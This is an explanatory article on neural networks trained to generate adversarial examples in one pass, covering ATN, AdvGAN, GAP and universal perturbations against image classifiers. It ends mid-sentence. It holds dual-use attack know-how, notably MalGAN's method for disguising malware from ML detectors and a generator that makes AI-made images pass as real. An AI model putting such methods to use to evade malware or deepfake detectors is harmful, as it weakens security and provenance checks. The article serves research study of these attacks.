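# Neural networks trained to generate adversarial examples in one pass

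## What does it mean to learn an attack instead of computing one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. People still see a dog in the altered copy, for example, but a model that labelled the original "dog" labels the copy something else. Most methods for making adversarial examples solve a new, small optimisation problem for each photograph. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, and Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, instead trained a neural network to produce the alteration, so a new photograph needs only one pass through that network.

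### Terms

A classifier is a function that takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Engineers train it with a loss L(x, y), a number that is small when the true label y scores well above the others and large when some other label scores well above y. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it.

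The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example partly by whether it still looks like a valid input to a human. This is hard to compute, so most papers instead set a perturbation budget ε, the largest amount by which any single pixel may change (the L-infinity norm). Pixels usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10 lets each one change by up to about 4% of that range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose beforehand.

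The model under attack is the victim, and attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with little or none, who may at most be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can also build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model whose gradients are available. If the example also fools the victim, it has transferred. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts earlier findings that classifiers with different designs or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

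Papers score attacks by fooling rate or by attack success rate, which are easy to confuse. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up with a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, with the label the attacker chose. Papers differ on which inputs they count when calculating the attack success rate.

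### Computing an attack

The cheapest well-known attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the whole budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

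FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%. This ε is large (about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale), though people can still read the digits. FGSM is limited because it measures the slope of the loss only at the original image and uses it for the whole step. Where the loss curves, the best direction at the start may be a poor one further along.

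Projected gradient descent, PGD, measures again as it goes. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes a short step of size α in the sign direction. It then moves any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge (the projection, written Π), recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats:

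xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

PGD is an iterative attack that starts over on each input, reusing no work from earlier ones. Running 40 steps on each of 10,000 images therefore takes 400,000 forward and backward passes. FGSM is the special case of PGD that takes a single step of length ε from the original image.

Nobody can check exactly how close PGD gets to the worst perturbation the budget allows, because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack will do much better, though they granted that an isolated higher peak could exist. So PGD gives a good estimate of the maximum loss, and that estimate never exceeds the true maximum.

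### Putting a network in place of the loop

A generator is a second neural network that replaces the loop. It takes in an image and outputs a pattern of the same size, so researchers borrow designs from image-to-image translation, most often an encoder-decoder. The encoder's layers shrink the image step by step to a coarse grid with many numbers at each position, and the decoder's layers enlarge it again. Skip connections usually carry fine detail from each encoder level to the matching decoder level, and a design that has them is called a U-Net. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, which disguises AI-made images so that detectors classify them as real. The network has about 8 million weights. Three encoder stages, with 32, 64 and 128 channels, each halve the image's width and height, a 256-channel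 stage sits at the bottom, and the decoder mirrors the encoder.

Poursaeed and colleagues train such a network by passing an image through the generator, scaling the output down if it exceeds the perturbation budget, and adding it to the image. They clip the sum to valid pixel values and feed it to the victim model, whose weights stay frozen. A fooling loss measures how far the victim is from making a mistake, and the gradient of that loss passes back through the victim to update the generator's weights. After training on many images, the generator can attack new ones without access to the victim. This type of attack is called semi-white-box because it needs the victim's gradients only during training. FGSM takes little computation, but it needs a gradient for every new image.

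The word "generator" comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, the discriminator tries to tell those images from real photographs, and each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. In an attack, the victim network replaces the discriminator and is not trained. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss and got worse results. Baluja and Fischer compare learned attacks to artistic style transfer, which may be a better analogy. The first programs that repainted photographs in a painter's style ran gradient descent on every photograph. Later ones trained a network once to approximate the result in a single pass.

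### Two objectives

Written side by side, the two kinds of attack solve different problems.

- Per input: for each x separately, find the δ within the budget that maximises L(x + δ, y).
- Learned: choose the generator's weights θ once, so as to maximise the average over all x of L(x + g_θ(x), y), where every output g_θ(x) stays within the budget.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, make the same distinction between what they call the point-wise attack and the function attack. In a point-wise attack, the attacker solves for a new perturbation each time, while in a function attack, the attacker solves for a rule that produces perturbations.

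Learning an attack and computing one use much the same gradient. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers the general case of training a model to predict the solutions of many similar optimisation problems. An iterative method uses the gradient to update one solution, whereas training uses the chain rule to carry that gradient back to the model's weights. All the problems share those weights, so training on one image can improve or worsen the model's attack on another. The term "amortise" comes from accounting, where it means spreading out a cost. Here, the computation used in training is spread over every input the model will handle. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it doesn't use the objective after training, and the generators above fit that description.

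The learned objective can never come out ahead. Take any generator and any input x. Its output g_θ(x) is one of the perturbations the budget allows, so the loss it reaches is at most the maximum over all of them. If that holds for each input separately, it holds for the average, and since it holds for every choice of θ it holds for the best one:

average of L(x + g_θ(x), y) ≤ average of max over δ of L(x + δ, y)

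The amortisation gap is the attack strength lost by using one trained network instead of optimising each input separately. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, use the term for variational autoencoders, which compress data into short codes. One shared encoder guesses the likely codes for every data point, whereas a slower method would fit them separately for each point.

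In experiments, researchers do not know the right-hand side for a deep network, so they use PGD's result instead. That result is an underestimate, so a generator can beat PGD without violating the inequality. The gap is also a difference in loss, while most papers report how many images are misclassified. An untargeted attacker gains nothing from raising the loss on an image that is already misclassified, so a generator can fall short in loss and still fool just as many images.

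### A linear victim and a curved one

Consider a classifier that multiplies three input values by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds the results, and labels the input "positive" if the total score is above zero. The input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the attacker can change each value by at most ε = 0.2, the best attack lowers the values with positive weights and raises the value with a negative weight, which gives the perturbation (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2). The new input (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the label flips. Of the eight ways to move each value up or down by 0.2, only this one flips the label, so a random choice would seldom work. The next best leaves the score at +0.1.

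The drop of 0.7 is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.2 × 3.5. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this sum grows with the number of input values while the budget per value stays fixed. An image has many thousands of values, so invisible changes to each can add up to a large change in score.

The slope of a linear score is the same everywhere, so (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) is the best perturbation for every input with a positive score. A generator that outputs this pattern regardless of its input has an amortisation gap of zero on those inputs. Inputs that score above 0.7 keep their label, but no other attack within the budget would flip them either. For inputs with a negative score, the attacker reverses all the signs, so a generator that handles both groups needs two outputs and a way to tell which applies. Haldar and Song describe the best attack on linear models as a piecewise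 constant function.

When the score is nonlinear, a single perturbation can stop being enough. Suppose the victim takes a single value x between 0 and 1 and computes the score 0.1 − (x − 0.5)², which is positive near the middle and negative near both ends. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both score 0.06. With ε = 0.2, the best attack moves the first down to 0.1 and the second up to 0.9, which changes both scores to −0.06 and flips both labels. A constant generator has to move both inputs in the same direction. If it always subtracts 0.2, it flips the first input but moves the second to 0.5, where the score rises to 0.1 and the victim is further from a mistake than before. If the loss is minus the score, the per-input attack averages 0.06 over the two inputs and the best constant generator averages −0.02, a gap of 0.08. A generator that outputs −0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and +0.2 for inputs above it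 closes this gap.

An ordinary neural network can only approximate that generator. The ideal rule jumps from −0.2 to +0.2 at 0.5, but the network's output varies continuously and has to pass through zero, so inputs near the jump get a weak perturbation. The jump is also a reason to train the generator on the loss directly instead of training it to copy PGD. At 0.5, perturbations of −0.2 and +0.2 are equally good, and a network trained to minimise its squared distance from both would output their average, which is no perturbation at all. The scattered peaks that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that this situation arises constantly in deep networks.

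Haldar and Song prove more generally that a large enough network can match the function from inputs to their best perturbations as closely as one likes, except on a thin set of inputs. Following the gradient uphill from any input leads to some peak of the loss, and inputs that lead to the same peak form a region. The best perturbation varies smoothly inside a region but can jump at its borders, which is where the thin set lies. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the network, and the proof that this function gives the best attack checks only the conditions for a local maximum. The network may also have to be very large. If the data vary in 20 independent directions and the attack function has smoothness 1 in the paper's measure, halving the guaranteed error takes a network about a million times larger.

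Evidence from the neighbouring field suggests that real gaps can be large. Cremer and colleagues compared shared encoders with point-by-point fitting and found that the amortisation gap made up about half of the total error on handwritten digits and over 70% on small colour photographs. They measured this on the training images, so unfamiliar inputs cannot be the cause. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the digits but did not close it. Amos adds that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of numbers. A perturbation for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is much larger, with 150,528 numbers.

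Yet Awad and colleagues found almost no loss of strength. Across 20 pairings of a detector with a source of synthetic images, the detectors caught about 90% of the fakes before the attack and 0.71% after one pass through the trained network. They caught 1.56% and 0.35% after two strong iterative attacks, and 2.9% after plain PGD. The comparison is loose, because the two strong attacks could change each pixel by at most 16, while the network was only penalized for its average change. The task may also be easy, because there are only two labels and every input starts on the same side of the boundary between them, much as in the linear example, where a single pattern worked for every input.

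## How did the first attack networks work?

Baluja and Fischer called their generator an adversarial transformation network. Each network aims for one label, so an attacker who wants a digit classifier to make every possible mistake has to train ten. Training looks for the weights that minimise two losses, summed over the training images:

β · distance(g(x), x) + distance(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

Here g is the generator, f is the victim and t is the chosen label. The left-hand term compares the altered image with the original, pixel by pixel. The right-hand term compares the victim's output on the altered image with the attacker's desired output, which the function r supplies. The weight β sets the penalty for changing the image. The penalty doesn't cap the size of a change, so the generator can make a large one wherever it reduces the right-hand term by more than it adds to the penalty. Poursaeed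 and colleagues saw this as a drawback because the changes might be noticeable, so they put a fixed limit on the changes their own generator could make.

The simplest r sets the victim's target output to a probability of 1 for the chosen label and 0 for every other label. To get that output, the generator would have to remove all the evidence for the true label, which takes a big change to the image. Baluja and Fischer used a milder r, which they called a reranking function. It copies the victim's probabilities for the original image, sets the chosen label's probability to 1.5 times the largest of them, and rescales them all to add up to 1.

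Suppose the victim is given an image of a 3 and outputs probabilities of 0.70 for "3", 0.20 for "8" and 0.10 for "7", and the attacker wants "7". The new value for "7" is 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05, and the three values add up to 1.95. Dividing by 1.95 gives 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". The ranking goes from 3, 8, 7 to 7, 3, 8, so the true label drops by only one place and the image can keep most of what makes it a 3. The function uses only the victim's output, so the attacker can train on unlabelled images.

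The network has two variants. The perturbation variant computes a change and adds it to the original image. The autoencoding variant redraws the whole image. It works like an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, except that one loss term pushes the copy towards the wrong label.

### Results on digits

Baluja and Fischer trained autoencoding networks of three designs against an MNIST classifier with 98.6% accuracy. With β at 0.010, the simplest design turned 69.1% of test digits into the chosen label. The rate rose to 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001, but the digits got visibly worse. Some conversions never worked at 0.010. For example, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that they could turn into a 1. In more than nine out of ten successful attacks, the original label ranked second, as the reranking was meant to ensure.

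Baluja and Fischer trained a network to attack one classifier, with β at 0.005, and found that its attacks transferred badly to four others. They then trained a new network against three of the five classifiers at once.

| Classifier under attack | Success, trained on the main classifier only | Success, trained on three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 82.5% | 93.6% (used in training) |
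| Same design, different starting weights | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Alternate 1 | 16.1% | 88.1% (used in training) |
| Alternate 2 | 7.7% | 82.7% (used in training) |
| Alternate 3 | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Most of the attacks made for one classifier failed on another, even when both had the same design and training data. Training against three classifiers roughly doubled the success rate on the two that the attack network had not trained against. Part of that gain could come from larger changes to the digits, because the training objective now had three fooling losses and still only one penalty on distance. But when Baluja and Fischer doubled β to 0.010, the success rates on those two classifiers rose slightly, to 37.9% and 70.2%, so I would not expect larger changes to explain the whole gain.

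The method can produce attacks that transfer well. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe a modified transformation network that came second in a contest for untargeted attacks. They replaced the distance penalty with a hard budget of 16, used a simpler fooling loss, and added random noise to each altered image before passing it to the victim during training. They trained the network against one photograph classifier, and it fooled seven others 90% of the time on average, compared with 31% for an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

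### Results on photographs

For photographs, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then one of the best classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 20 networks, one for each combination of five set-ups and four labels, and tested each on 1,000 photographs. Training lasted only a tenth of one pass through the collection.

| Network | Weights | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
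|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws the image, starts from the victim's early layers | 3.4 million | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redraws the image, uses resizing layers | 3.8 million | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Redraws the image, larger encoder-decoder | 12.8 million | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |
| Adds a perturbation, starts from the victim's early layers | 3.4 million | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
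| Adds a perturbation, fully connected layers | 233.7 million | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |

The design that starts from the victim's early layers was tested in both variants, and redrawing the image worked better than adding a perturbation to it for all four target labels. The failures on "volcano" are odd, because the trial runs used to choose the learning rate and loss weights targeted only "volcano".

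The two variants also produced different kinds of change. The perturbation networks mostly ignored the photograph and added nearly the same pattern every time. One of them put a faint soccer ball in the lower left corner. They had come close to producing a universal perturbation, which Poursaeed and colleagues set out to generate deliberately. The redrawing networks adapted to each photograph. They blur fine detail whether or not they attack, so they already incur a distance penalty around edges and textures, and extra changes there add little to it. In a photograph of a dog, for example, many of them left the sky almost unchanged and altered the edges of the face.

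### AdvGAN's three losses

A pixel-by-pixel distance is a crude measure of whether an image looks real. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, brought back the discriminator from GANs to judge realism instead. Their method, AdvGAN, trains a generator G that outputs a perturbation, and it has three losses:

L = L_fool + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

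The fooling loss is the highest score among the other labels minus the chosen label's score. If the chosen label scores 2 and the highest-scoring other label scores 5, the loss is 3. When the chosen label is ahead, the loss is zero and does not affect training.

L_GAN comes from the discriminator D, which learns to output 1 for original images and 0 for altered ones. The penalty on the generator grows as D's output for its altered image falls below 1.

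The hinge loss is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), where ‖G(x)‖ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of its summed squared pixel changes). The loss is zero for any perturbation shorter than c and equals the excess length for a longer one, whereas Baluja and Fischer's penalty is positive for any change, however small. Xiao and colleagues also held all attacks in their comparisons to a hard limit of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

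In the semi-white-box setting, a term Xiao and colleagues introduced, AdvGAN made classifiers output the attacker's chosen label in over 90% of attacks. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) lists AdvGAN's success rates as 97.9% on one MNIST classifier and 94.7% and 99.3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### What does the discriminator add?

Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the loss. On MNIST, with the budget fixed at 0.3, attacks trained with the full loss succeeded 98.3% of the time. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%. Also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on length, which makes the loss close to Baluja and Fischer's, lowered it to 86.2%.

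The rise from 86.2% to 91.1% makes sense, because a plain penalty pulls the perturbation below the allowed size, while the hinge lets it reach the limit. The rise from 91.1% to 98.3% is harder to explain. The discriminator is meant to make the images realistic, and adding that requirement can't improve the best fooling loss the generator could reach. It can only raise the success rate by improving training or by helping the attack work on new images. The comparison may also be uneven, because the reduced losses, as printed, have no adjustable weights, and a better weighting might have closed some of the gap.

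Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results with a discriminator, which suggests the opposite, but they give no numbers. Their remark also concerns a different task, in which the generator turns one fixed noise pattern into one perturbation for all images, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other.

In *NODE-AdvGAN*, Xie, Wu and He (2024) trained a generator with AdvGAN's losses on CIFAR-10 and varied the weights α and β between 0.0001 and 1. They measured attack success and structural similarity, a score for how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local pattern. Giving the fooling loss more weight raised attack success, while the discriminator and the hinge raised similarity. The average of the two scores was highest with both weights at 0.01. This is the trade-off one would expect, but it conflicts with the ablation by Xiao and colleagues, in which the discriminator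 raised attack success. No run removed the discriminator entirely, so the experiment doesn't show how much the hinge would have achieved alone.

Dong and colleagues used no discriminator at all and still fooled most of their victims. A strong attack clearly doesn't need one.

The main evidence on realism is a study with people. Xiao and colleagues made 100 altered photographs that all fooled an ImageNet classifier. They showed online workers each one beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 500 choices, the workers picked the altered photograph 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the budget allowed changes of only 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, which are hard to see whatever produces them. The study also didn't test images from a generator trained without a discriminator, so the small budget alone may explain the result.

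I think a discriminator is one way to keep changes small, and that it adds little once a hard budget already limits them. It may matter more when the budget is loose, as on MNIST, where a change of 0.3 is easy to see. A convincing test would compare generators with and without a discriminator at the same budget, with the weights tuned separately for each, and have people judge both sets of images.

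### Copying a black-box victim

Training AdvGAN requires the victim's gradients. When Xiao and colleagues had only the victim's outputs, they tried two forms of distillation, which trains a surrogate network to reproduce those outputs.

In static distillation, the attacker sends the victim a set of ordinary images, fits the surrogate to the answers, and then trains the generator against the finished surrogate. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between two steps:

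- Train the generator and the discriminator for a while against the current surrogate.
- Send the generator's new images to the victim, and update the surrogate to match the victim's answers on those images as well as on the ordinary ones.

Dynamic distillation succeeded much more often than static distillation. Against a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate from 10.3% to 78.5%, and against a wider version of that network, from 13.3% to 81.8%. Against the three MNIST victims, the rate rose from 30.7% to 93.4%, from 66.6% to 90.1%, and from 87.3% to 94.0%. The last of these victims had the same design as the surrogate, which probably explains why static distillation did so well against it.

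Attacks trained on a static surrogate can fail on the victim model even when the two models agree on nearly every ordinary image. Training pushes the generator towards images that the surrogate misclassifies, and the surrogate was never trained to match the victim's outputs on such images. Many of the weaknesses the generator finds are therefore specific to the surrogate. Dynamic distillation compares the two models' outputs on each batch and corrects the surrogate where they disagree, so the generator has to learn different perturbations.

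The attacker has to send the victim model new queries in every round of training, and the method as described fits the surrogate to the victim's full output, which many systems don't reveal. The scores also don't measure transfer in the usual sense, because the attacker used the victim's outputs to train the attack.

### MalGAN and malware detectors

The same alternation had already appeared in computer security. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) built a generator called MalGAN to get malicious programs past detectors that use machine learning. The detectors in their experiments describe a program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function, such as one for writing files.

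An attacker can't change such features slightly, and removing one may break the program, so MalGAN only adds features. Its generator takes the malware's features and ten random numbers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The random numbers let it produce several disguised versions of the same program. MalGAN switches on every feature whose number is above 0.5 and keeps all the original ones. For example, if a program has features (1, 0, 0, 1) and the generator outputs (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1), only the second number is above 0.5, so the disguised program has features (1, 1, 0, 1).

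Rounding to 0 or 1 leaves no gradient to train on. During training, MalGAN skips the rounding and takes the larger of the original feature and the generator's number in each position, which gives (1, 0.8, 0.4, 1) here. The gradient can then reach the generator through the two middle positions.

MalGAN replaces the usual GAN discriminator with a substitute detector, so no network checks whether its output looks like a real program. The substitute learns to copy how the victim detector labels benign programs and the generator's latest disguised malware. It has the same role as the surrogate in dynamic distillation, but it learns only from the labels "malware" and "benign".

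Hu and Tan tested six kinds of detector on programs from a collection of 180,000, about 30% of them malware. Before the attack, the detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the malware in the test set. Afterwards, none caught more than 0.2%. When the attacker and the detector trained on separate sets of programs, the highest detection rate after the attack was 2.11%, by a decision tree.

Hu and Tan also adapted an iterative attack that adds one feature at a time, using a substitute fitted once to the original programs. The victim, a random forest, still detected 90.96% of the test malware. Refitting the substitute at each step lowered detection to 46.18% on the programs used for fitting, but detection stayed at 90.12% on new programs, where the generator's attack still worked. A substitute fitted once was also a poor guide in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and these results suggest that refitting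 alone may not be enough.

In another experiment, Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on MalGAN's adversarial examples, and it then caught all of them. They retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection fell back to zero within one pass through the data. This happened in all ten rounds they ran.

These results have a major limitation. Hu and Tan changed lists of features, but never rebuilt a working program or got one past a commercial antivirus product. They also assumed that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. Later work moved closer to real files. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes an improved MalGAN that borrows features from harmless software, and a system called GAPGAN that attacks detectors at the byte level.

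### The MNIST challenge and defended victims

AdvGAN's best-known score, 92.76%, comes from a public contest that Mądry's group ran in 2017. Entrants attacked an MNIST classifier that the group had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. The group published the classifier's design and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The contest's page, GitHub's *mnist challenge* (2017), ranks attacks by the accuracy the classifier keeps, so a lower number is better for the attacker. AdvGAN left the classifier with 92.76% accuracy, which means that about 7% of the digits got a wrong label, including any that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, mistakenly quote the figure as an attack success rate.

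AdvGAN was still the best black-box entry. The runner-up, which ran PGD on three hardened copies of the classifier, left the classifier with 93.54% accuracy, or 78 more correct digits out of 10,000 than AdvGAN did. AdvGAN remains at the top of that table, but the organisers closed the table to new entries on October 15, 2017, less than three weeks after AdvGAN's entry, so no attack published since could have displaced it.

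The organisers then released the secret weights and opened a second table for white-box attacks. There, one run of PGD with 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy, only slightly lower than AdvGAN had reached without the weights. PGD with 50 random restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, and the organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022. Xiao and colleagues report 88.93% for AdvGAN with white-box access, against 93.66% for PGD. They measured both on a different classifier, which the organisers had made public from the start, so the AdvGAN figure can't be compared directly with those in the white-box table.

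The model attacked in the contest was also robust only in a narrow sense. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that its defence was highly vulnerable when attackers measured their changes by overall length or by the number of pixels altered, rather than by the largest change to any pixel.

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on defended classifiers, assuming an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They trained the generator against an ordinary classifier and then tried its images on a hardened version with the same design. The attacks succeeded 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN beat both FGSM and a slower optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but most of its attacks still failed. The tests don't show how a hardened classifier would fare against a generator trained on it directly.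 Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a weaker attacker, and argued that success under such conditions is a sign of a robust attack.

### Successors

Later versions of AdvGAN changed the generator's input, its training signal or its internal structure.

AdvGAN++ changed the generator's input to random noise and the features that the victim's last convolutional layer computes for the image. Baluja and Fischer had similarly fed their networks a late layer of the victim alongside the image, which changed the success rate by less than four percentage points in eight of nine settings. For AdvGAN++, Mangla and colleagues report small gains over AdvGAN on undefended victims, from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 97.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Their gains on defended victims are larger, but their table swaps AdvGAN's figures for two of the defences (AdvGAN++ is ahead either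 way). The design also loses much of the advantage of a semi-white-box attack, because the attacker needs part of the victim for every new image.

GE-AdvGAN changed AdvGAN's training signal to improve transfer. AdvGAN passes the gradient of the fooling loss at the altered image back to the generator. Zhu and colleagues instead make ten copies of the altered image, add noise to each, and randomly strengthen or weaken its coarse and fine patterns. They average the gradients over the copies and pass back only the signs of the average. With a budget of 16, average success over seven ImageNet classifiers was between 24.5% and 44.7% for AdvGAN, depending on the surrogate, and more than 76% for GE-AdvGAN.

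I would discount that comparison somewhat, because the AdvGAN in it was probably not well trained. It fooled its own surrogate, Inception-v3, only 54.7% of the time. Xiao and colleagues had reported 100% on the same model, with about a sixth of the perturbation budget and on the harder task of forcing a chosen label, though they tested only 100 photographs.

NODE-AdvGAN changed the generator's structure so that it moves the image in five small steps, using the same six-layer network for each. This resembles an iterative attack but doesn't use the victim's gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 15, the change raised untargeted success against a DenseNet-121 classifier from 74.7% to 87.1%. Against a ResNet-34, success rose only from 86.9% to 89.4%, while a ten-step iterative attack reached 97.5%.

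Xie and colleagues also found that a generator trained with a budget of 10 and then used with a budget of 15 transferred better than one trained and used at 15. For attacks built on the classifier VGG-16 and tested on the ResNet-34, the success rate rose from 45.6% to 71.2%. They had chosen the value of 10 by checking transfer to three other classifiers, which did not include the ResNet-34. Those three are also victims in the final results, so the scores on them are likely to be somewhat inflated.

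## Can one network produce perturbations that work on any image?

Some of Baluja and Fischer's networks added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, although the training objective didn't require this. A universal perturbation is a single pattern deliberately made to fool the victim when added to most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. Their method loops over a set of photographs. Whenever the current pattern fails on a photograph, the method finds the smallest further change that fools the victim, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It stops once the pattern fools a chosen share of the set. To attack a new photograph, the attacker only has to add the pattern to it.

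In December 2017, three groups posted papers that used a generator instead of the loop. Poursaeed and colleagues posted first, Hayes and Danezis (2017) posted *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* 12 hours later, and Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) posted *NAG* three days after that. All three generators turn random noise into a perturbation without taking the image as input.

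A universal attack is more constrained than the attacks in the earlier sections. In terms of the average loss an attacker can reach:

best single pattern ≤ best generator that sees the image ≤ best attack on each image separately

The first inequality holds because a generator that sees the image can still output the same pattern for every image. The difference between the two sides of the second inequality is the amortisation gap.

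### Hayes and Danezis

Hayes and Danezis's generator takes 100 random numbers and outputs a pattern the size of the image. They scale the pattern to a tenth of the budget at first, and raise the scale whenever training stalls. They then add the pattern to a photograph, clip the sum to valid pixel values and pass it to the victim. The loss is

max(log p_c − log p_other, 0) + α · ‖δ‖

Here p_c is the victim's probability for the label it gave the original photograph, p_other is its highest probability for any other label, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the pattern. If p_c is 0.7 and p_other is 0.2, the first term is 1.25. The term falls to zero once p_other reaches p_c, so photographs on which the pattern already fools the victim no longer affect it.

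With a budget of 10, the generator beat the iterative attack on all six target networks. On ImageNet, VGG-19's error rate was 29% without any attack, 82.3% with the iterative attack's patterns and 84.6% with the generator's. The widest margin was on CIFAR-10, where another VGG-19's error rate was 57.2% with the iterative attack and 66.6% with the generator. Hayes and Danezis say that their method consistently outperforms the earlier attack, but it did worse on four of the six networks when they limited the pattern's overall length instead of its largest change.

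The random input made little difference. Generators trained on one fixed set of random numbers performed within about a percentage point of those trained on fresh ones. Two patterns from the same generator also looked alike, with a structural similarity of up to about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Hayes and Danezis point out that the pixel differences between such patterns kept growing during training, so the generator did learn more than one pattern, although nothing in their loss rewards variety.

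### GAP

Poursaeed and colleagues call their method GAP. They train the universal version like their generators that take a photograph, except that the input is a noise image, drawn once with every value between 0 and 1 and then kept fixed. They multiply the generator's raw pattern by min(1, ε/‖pattern‖) to fit the budget, then add the result to every photograph in a batch.

Suppose a raw pattern has the values (25, −10, 5) and the budget is 10. The rescaling multiplies every value by 0.4, which gives (10, −4, 2). PGD's projection would change only the first value, cutting it to 10. Rescaling keeps the pattern's shape but weakens all of it when one value is too large.

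The untargeted loss is −log H, where H = −log p is the cross-entropy and p is the probability the victim model assigns to the true label. For a targeted attack, the loss is log H, where p is now the probability of the chosen label.

The extra logarithm changes which photographs have the most influence on training. Suppose the network still classifies one photograph correctly, with p = 0.90, and already misclassifies another, with p = 0.01. If the generator maximised H without the logarithm, the gradient on the true label's score would have size 1 − p, which is 0.10 for the first photograph and 0.99 for the second. The photograph that is already misclassified would therefore dominate training. Taking the logarithm divides each gradient by H, which changes the sizes to 0.95 and 0.21. The correctly classified photograph now has more influence, which suits an attack that has to fool the network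 on as many photographs as possible.

With a budget of 10, GAP fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of ImageNet's validation photographs, against 78.3% for the iterative attack, and VGG-19 on 80.1%, against 77.8%. (Poursaeed and colleagues misprint the 78.3% as 78.8%.) GAP also had the higher rate in a third comparison, 82.7% to 78.9%, but it attacked Inception-v3, while the iterative attack was run on GoogLeNet, an older, related network. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried limiting the pattern's overall length to 2,000, or about 5 levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. Under that limit, GAP did better on VGG-16 (93.9% to 90.3%) and VGG-19 (94.9% to 84.5%) but worse on ResNet-152 (79.5% to 88.5%).

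Targeted universal patterns are harder to make, because one pattern has to push every photograph towards the same label. GAP's patterns made Inception-v3 output the chosen label 52.0% of the time, averaged over ten randomly chosen labels.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tested each length-limited pattern on victims it was not made for:

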